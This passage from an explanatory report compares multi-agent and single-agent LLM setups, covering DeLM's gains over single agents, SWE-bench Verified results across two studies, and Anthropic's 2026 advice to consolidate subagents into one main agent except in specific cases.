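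DeLM's results do not fit a threshold at 45 percent, since its single agents scored between 72 and 88 percent on the long tasks and two-agent teams still improved on them. The contrast between the two studies is sharpest on SWE-bench Verified. In the first study, single agents solved 52 percent of the tasks and teams did slightly worse. In the second, single agents solved about 55 percent and DeLM gained nine points. DeLM's log and shared files may explain the difference, but the models also differ, and the first study used only 20 of the benchmark's tasks with each model. Its best team trailed by 1.1 points, or about two tasks out of 160.

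Newer advice from a model developer also favors fewer agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommends that companies fold many of their subagents back into one main agent, which loads instructions and tools when it needs them. In comparisons at several customers, such an agent often produced better work than a team of specialists, usually at lower cost and with less delay. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, adds that one customer measured about twice the speed and that the customers are unnamed.

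These reports come from a vendor, concern business software, and describe teams divided like a company's departments rather than by the parts of a task. Anthropic still recommends subagents when one agent's context grows so long that its work suffers, when its tools or instructions conflict, or when several jobs can run in parallel with separate contexts. DeLM's long tasks fit the last case, but most of the questions Han and Zhang used to test LbMAS fit none.
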